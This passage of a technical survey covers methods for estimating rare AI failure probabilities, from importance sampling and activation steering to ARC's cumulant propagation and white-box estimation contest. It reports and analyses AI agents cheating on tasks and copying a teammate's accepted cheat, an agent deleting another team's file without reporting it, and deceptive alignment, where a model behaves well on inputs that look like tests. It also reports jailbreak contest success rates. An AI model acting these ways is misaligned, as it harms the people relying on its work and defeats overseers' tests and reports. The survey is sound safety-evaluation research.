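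Angell and colleagues use a probability of 10⁻⁴ to mean one in 10,000 answers to a particular question, while Wu and Hilton use it to mean that one in 10,000 prompts produces the token every time.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods against directly measured probabilities. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as hexadecimal characters, English words in random order and fragments of Python. For each combination they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The measured probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens.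 A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means they draw more of the prompts that make the target token likely and then reweight them. One adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately, using the network's gradients. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that only have an effect together.

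The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so n samples of each part give n² combinations. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts take values that each occur once in 10,000 prompts. If the parts are independent, the token has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 65,536 prompts will almost certainly not produce it. But they will contain about 6.6 examples of each unusual value. These make about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations, so QLD correctly estimates the probability as 10⁻⁸ even if no prompt produces the token.

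Uncorrelated parts need not be independent, however. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its score improved but levelled off at a worse value than importance sampling's, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

To score an estimate u of a true probability v, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

v/u − ln(v/u) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two. A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of prompt.

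| Transformer | Same guess for every token | Normal fit | QLD | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performs best at every model size, but none of the methods is precise. Overestimating every probability elevenfold, or underestimating every one almost fourfold, would give a loss of 1.48. Even these scores overstate the methods' accuracy. Many raw estimates were 0, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

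The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, still prefers extrapolation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that the researchers left out more advanced sampling methods because of this preference, so the gap may be wider than the table shows. They prefer extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be infeasible. For example, if a model computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number, nobody knows how to find an input with a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is plainly about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate consists of the bad inputs found. Training with an estimate that needs no bad inputs could also reduce failures that no search can reach. ARC has since pursued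 this idea by estimating averages from a network's weights.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that prompts made of independent random tokens are very different from real ones, and that a developer worried about one particular token could block it. They point out that the definition can be extended to more complex events, for example by using a second model to check whether the first one's code contains bugs. The estimate then depends on how reliably the second model detects them.

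### A fairer score for tiny probabilities

The choice of loss can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu want a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that gives an estimator the best expected score for reporting its actual estimate of the probability. The squared error of the logarithm, a common choice, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that, given what an estimator has observed, a token's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The chance of seeing the token on the next prompt is then the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. But reporting 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times too low, minimizes the expected squared log error.

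The Itakura–Saito loss is proper, but infinite for an estimate of 0. Their replacement is

v^(α−2) · ∫ (t − v)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from v to u.

The factor in front makes equal relative errors count about equally for common and rare tokens. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at u = 0, so estimates no longer need rescaling. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. When ε is close to 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss again, and α = 1.5 gives a loss of 2.96 for a tenfold error in either direction.

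A newly proposed estimator applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary prompts, then moves a population of simulated activations through increasing thresholds for the target token's lead over other tokens. At α = 1.5, it beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting. QLD tends to overestimate, and the loss at α = 2 penalizes overestimates lightly.

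Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious auditor may prefer QLD. That is defensible, but QLD's bias comes from a false assumption and varies with the token. An auditor who wants to err on the high side could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a stated safety factor.

Splitting in activation space gives guarantees only for the fitted distribution, and a simulated activation may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts to a poor fit in the tail. They also found that the method's advantage is concentrated among the rarest tokens, where the reference values are least certain.

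### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives many more prompts than its developer could test. They use a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. As the number of prompts n grows, −log r for the worst prompt tends to fall as a power of n. They estimate r(x) for each test prompt, fit a straight line to the ten highest values on suitable logarithmic scales, and extend the line to larger n.

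For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so it has been multiplied by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase in prompts has the same effect, the magnitude will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, and the worst prompt will fail with probability 0.2% and 1.7% respectively.

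The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly defined r(x) as the probability that the model outputs one fixed sentence containing harmful information, although a model could word the same information in many other ways.

The new method forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts using samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated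 the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

A smaller test sampled 100 or 500 whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and used a keyword check to judge them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single prompt fails often, because many small probabilities add up. This finding depends less on the extrapolation.

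All of this assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, which they note could occur if, for example, adversaries adapt to the model. A line fitted to ten points also cannot reveal kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

### An unsafe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

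| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | With at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering. They average the model's activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones, then add the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model generates text. They sample answers from this unsafe version and reweight them to estimate the original model's rate.

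The weights vary widely because strong steering produces answers that the original model would hardly ever write, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models, or steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. They choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

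They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The evidence at that level is weak because the reference values come from only 10,000 plain answers. A reference value of 10⁻⁴ therefore means a single harmful answer, which is compatible with any probability from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. The method is better supported for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above. Some of its estimates are far lower, down to 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and 10,000 answers are too few to check them.

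The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded, so a rate measured for one wording is poor evidence about a topic. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 19% for one paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences somewhat, but plain sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner.

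They also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of one in the first group. Predicting the effect of rewordings is much easier than predicting the effect of new requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out independent tests of most commercial models.

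### Runaway answers from open and closed models

Eshra and colleagues need no weights because they take all the randomness from the prompt. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and maps them to 40 points in the embedding space of a small open model, where every token has a position. It picks the token nearest to each point and sends the resulting text to the model under test. This gives an exact, reproducible input distribution, though the 40 tokens may not form a sentence. Multilevel splitting then moves the random numbers towards prompts with worse results.

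The paper measures two failures that a program can detect without a judge: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. The table shows the estimated probability of the first failure for some of the models. The middle column uses prompts built from the tested model's own embeddings, and the last column uses prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings.

| Model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
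|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | – | 0.034% |

For Nemotron Nano, changing the source of the prompts changes the probability almost 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The closed models' results also depend on the product built around each model. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which partly explains that model's low rate.

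Many of these failures were not rare. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 random prompts caused the failure, and RARETRAP stopped there and reported the estimate from that plain sample. Splitting also added little for GPT-5.4. It used 1,900 runs, and the same number of plain runs would have found about 25 overlong answers, giving a relative standard error of 20%. The benefit is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 plain runs would have found about one overlong answer.

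Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In each case, the average of the five runs was within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, and say that much smaller estimates have not been validated.

### Errors in the judge

Length is easy to measure, but harm and cheating need a judge. If the judge misses a share m of bad answers and wrongly flags a share w of good ones, the measured rate is

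v(1 − m) + (1 − v)w,

where v is the true rate. For common failures, small errors hardly matter. But with v = 10⁻⁴, m = 10% and w = 0.1%, the measured rate is about 0.11%, eleven times too high, and more samples only make the wrong figure more precise. One can correct for w if it is known, but it has to be known very accurately. To show with 95% confidence that w is below 10⁻⁵, someone would have to check about 300,000 harmless answers by hand and find that the judge had flagged none.

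Errors by the judge affect the finding that most models eventually answer harmful requests. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer in 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge that Angell and colleagues used must have done better on Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, their rate could not have exceeded about 2 in 100,000 answers. The judge's error rate could have been higher for the other models, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

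When failures are rare, people can read every flagged answer and throw out the false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, did this when it searched for cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It warns that its tool may have missed cases, and that its figures show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its own automated monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the resulting rates as lower bounds. The known examples include only cheating that somebody had recognised, so the monitor may miss more of the subtler kinds.

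*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks and automatically detects whether an agent uses them, so it needs no judge. This largely removes labelling errors, but the failure rate is measured on tasks with planted loopholes, and ordinary tasks may have fewer or different ones.

### People who search for failures

A failure rate over a fixed set of prompts also gives little evidence of how a model will behave with users who keep trying until something works. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website launched in December 2026, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. In an earlier contest on 22 models, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%.

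These percentages are averages over attempts, so they depend on who makes the attempts. Of the 4,508 participants whose attempts produced the 2.8% rate, only 1,179 ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. Excluding the unsuccessful participants would raise a model's measured rate even though the model had not changed. Someone who has found a working prompt can also reuse it, so their later attempts may succeed far more than 2.8% of the time.

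Prompts can fall outside the tested distribution even without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that share their work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A developer who tested each agent separately would have measured a low rate that no longer applied once a teammate cheated.

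### What a published cheating rate averages over

Published rates also differ in their denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Models passed in 41.5% of runs and passed honestly in 26.1%, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs. Earlier audits had reported much lower rates. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. But the audits differed in the models they tested, how they detected cheating and what they counted.

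Prompting the models with strict instructions against cheating and a warning of automatic failure reduced their cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis also reports that the strictest instructions made four models cheat more. But each model did only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case changes its rate by more than four percentage points, and some of these increases could easily be due to chance.

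Gray Swan's cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

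An average cheating rate of 8.0% across 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Adding 25 scenarios in which neither agent cheats would halve both agents' average rates. If half of a company's work resembled those two scenarios and the rest resembled the other 23, the first agent would cheat in 8% of runs and the second in 50%.

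Using the same scenarios for every model makes the comparison fair in one respect. Modest changes to the mix of scenarios are unlikely to eliminate a gap as wide as that between 0.8% and 18.6%, but they could easily reverse the order of two models with similar rates. To predict the rate in its own use, a company would need the rate for each scenario and an estimate of how often its agents will encounter each one. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

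## Estimating the average from the weights without running the network

The worst failures of an AI system may be too rare to appear in any sample a developer could practically test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to estimate the probability of such failures from a network's weights. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that might suggest building a doomsday device in response to some project descriptions. Suppose a second network, the detector, outputs 1 for catastrophic suggestions and 0 for all others. The assistant and the detector together form one larger network, and its average output is the probability of a catastrophic suggestion.

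ARC is especially worried about deceptive alignment, in which a harmful model behaves well on inputs that look like tests. Such a model could pass both random sampling and adversarial search. ARC argues that it would still occasionally misclassify a test as real use, so its probability of catastrophe would be tiny but much higher than a harmless model's. Even a rough estimate of that probability could distinguish the two. The argument assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, which ARC does not yet know how to build.

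### Three independent conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a simple example to show how much structure can help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the weights show that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ draws. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million draws each, or 3·10⁶ in total.

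These figures are right as orders of magnitude, but that many draws give a very imprecise estimate. A million draws have a 37% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million condition. With three conditions, there is a 75% chance that at least one count is zero, which makes the whole estimate zero. A standard error of 10% takes about 3 × 10⁸ draws per condition. Direct sampling would take 10²⁰ draws, still about 100 billion times as many as all three conditions together.

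However, this estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. Suppose some rare feature of the input, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, makes all three true at once. It raises the probability of each condition by only 0.1%, too little to detect with those 3 × 10⁸ draws. Yet the probability of a catastrophe would then be about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method for language models, has the same weakness.

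### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate averages from the weights of fully connected networks with random weights. Each network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons and n outputs, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of each layer's activations with numbers called cumulants. It calculates these from the previous layer's cumulants, without running the network on any input.

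The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single variable X is the average of (X − mean)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Third- and higher-order cumulants can also involve several variables. All cumulants above second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how far a distribution departs from normal.

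Multiplying by a weight matrix W is the easy part. If a layer's activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the next layer's weighted sums have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher-order cumulants follow a similar rule.

The ReLU step is harder because ReLU is not linear. Wu and colleagues replace it with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a normal distribution. For a standard normal z, it begins

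ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

Stopping at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error. The expansion also gives the covariance between two neurons. If their weighted sums are standard normal with correlation ρ, their ReLU outputs have covariance

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + …

In a wide random network, ρ is typically about 1/√n for two different neurons, or 0.06 when n = 256, so the later terms contribute little. The method calculates variances separately because ρ is 1 for a neuron paired with itself, which makes the later terms significant. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

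### A small example

The network ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1), with x and y independent standard normal variables, is small enough to work through by hand.

1. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their other cumulants are 0.
2. ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) each have mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326.
3. Cumulants of independent variables add up, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1 has mean −0.202, variance 0.682 and third cumulant 0.653.
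4. If this sum were normal, the average output of the last ReLU would be 0.238. The third cumulant adds (0.653/6) × 0.139 = 0.015, where 0.139 is ReLU's third Hermite coefficient at this mean and variance.

The estimate is 0.253, and the true average is 0.256. Including the third cumulant reduces the error from 7% to about 1%.

A sum of only two terms is difficult because it is far from normal. If a neuron adds up n independent terms, with the weights scaled to keep the variance fixed, its third cumulant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the method suits wide networks. But a wide network also has many more cumulants, because neurons in the later layers depend on one another. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants, many of them duplicates. The fastest version of the method stores them in compressed form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about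 n.

### The guarantee for wide networks

For a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n^K. From this, Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version of their method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Monte Carlo sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's speed advantage grows in proportion to n.

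The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and for ε² between some fixed power of 1/n and about 1/n². Its constants depend on the number of layers, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the method has an advantage. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU, but so far the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

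Those experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with reference values from 17 billion random inputs per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the version with fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method's errors seem to grow in proportion to (L/n)^K, while sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

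The method also compares better with sampling on operation counts than on running time. The programs often took longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, although Wu and colleagues made little attempt to optimise them.

For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a function that outputs 1 above a threshold of 3 and 0 below it. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random draws. Its typical error was less than 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, where a sample of that size would contain no event about 99% of the time. Down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, it beat plain sampling, two ways of extrapolating from a sample, and the constant guess of zero. For small enough probabilities, no method tested did much better than guessing zero. They did not compare it with importance sampling or multilevel splitting, the natural competitors at these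 probabilities. In an earlier document on tail risk, ARC acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network with eight neurons per hidden layer to imitate a random one with 16, by following the gradient of the estimated error. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. This may be because random sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, while the errors of a fixed formula can bias the training in the same direction at every step.

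### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a method based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every kind of network, there should be an estimator that takes a particular network's weights and an explanation of their structure. In the time it takes to run the network N times, the estimator should achieve a mean squared error no larger than that of N random draws. The explanation may be as long as the weights, up to a constant factor, and need not be human-readable. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

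The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, because the structural analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to resemble those 100. A mechanistic estimator may therefore run the network, as long as it does not treat the tested inputs as representative.

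The principle is bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Refuting it would require a kind of network for which no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, whatever explanation it is given. Nobody can prove that such a kind exists without a definition of "mechanistic", and a failed attempt to match sampling shows little because a better estimator or explanation might exist. For now, the principle is more useful as a research goal than as a testable hypothesis. Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or at very high precision with the width fixed.

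A counterexample has disproved a stronger version of the principle, ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. That speedup would make the estimator's "cumulative squared error" finite. For sampling it is infinite, because the squared error after N draws is proportional to 1/N and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They also found estimators that achieve the speedup on several problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to match sampling.

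### The 2026 contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that cumulant propagation breaks down as networks get deeper, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

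In the first prize round, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, sampling did better than ARC had hoped. The table gives scores from three entrants' write-ups. Each score combines the mean squared error with the share of the budget used, and lower is better.

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* | Runs the same carefully spaced inputs through every network | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
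| Monte Carlo reference in the same write-up | Random inputs | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | Carries moments from layer to layer | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* | Modified cumulant propagation | about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |

Both entries that avoided sampling scored worse than plain Monte Carlo. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) confirms that the best methods in this round were mostly variations on sampling. The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

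The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64 in the second round, so if the error is proportional to (L/n)^K, third-order propagation became about 500 times more accurate. Sampling became no more accurate, because the budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network in both rounds. A win for cumulant propagation in the second round would therefore support the theory for wide networks, but would not overturn the first round's result for deep ones. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and one entrant said winners would be announced on 15 November, but no final results appear to have been published by early December.

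### Random networks and hard networks

The success on random networks is compatible with the theorems showing that integration is hard in the worst case. The hard cases are networks constructed to encode a logical formula, whereas Wu and colleagues average their error over random weights, which almost never encode one. If the mean squared error over random networks is ε², at most 1% of the networks can have an error above 10ε. But a class of networks that occurs with probability 10⁻³⁰ could have errors as large as 10¹⁴ε and add only about 1% to the mean squared error.

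For any fixed K, cumulant propagation runs in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, it therefore cannot always distinguish a zero integral from a positive one on the networks that Feischl and colleagues built from formulas. This does not contradict the matching sampling principle either, because the principle requires only the accuracy of sampling, and sampling cannot make this distinction in polynomial time.

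Training selects weights for the behavior they produce, so a trained network is not a random draw. It could belong to the 1% with large errors, and the theorem gives no way to check. Branch and bound gives a proved bound for the network in question, and random sampling gives a confidence bound that holds for any weights, but cumulant propagation gives only an estimate, with no limit on its error for that network. A developer could compare the estimate with a random sample when failures are common, but not when they are too rare to sample, which is when the estimate would be most useful.

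### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, because training starts there. The inductive step would keep the estimate accurate through each step of training. Some high-order cumulants may become important in a trained network, so ARC wants to give the estimator "advice" about which ones to track and update this advice whenever the weights change.

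One form of advice could be a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. The distribution would act as a compressed description of the weights, and the trained network would be a typical sample from it. ARC doubts that this idea works exactly as stated. For example, a model might first scramble its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the useful description would then be of the scrambled result.

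By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. It did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its alternative method stores coefficients of the network's Hermite expansion as advice and uses them to calculate the output's cumulants as an infinite sum. ARC did not yet have an efficient way to compute this sum in general.

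The plan requires watching the training because the network's structure may be hard to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, no feasible analysis of the weights alone could beat running the network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, proposes recording each new piece of structure as training creates it. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computation as the training. Doubling the computation seems reasonable if the estimate is reliable, but no experiment has shown that it is for a realistic trained network.

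In the online discussion of the contest, one entrant asked for a second leaderboard with trained networks, where different techniques should work. The criticism is fair because success on random weights may depend on their lack of structure, and training adds structure. The personal account concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. It calls for good toy examples and warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

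Cumulant propagation starts from a distribution with known cumulants, but the cumulants of real inputs are usually unknown. ARC proposes learning the input distribution from examples and then analysing the network on the learned distribution. It considers sampling acceptable for this step because training may have shaped the weights to look safe, while nobody has shaped the natural data to deceive. But a learned distribution is least reliable for rare inputs, which matter most for rare failures. Parulekar and Liu had the same problem with the distribution they fitted to language-model activations.
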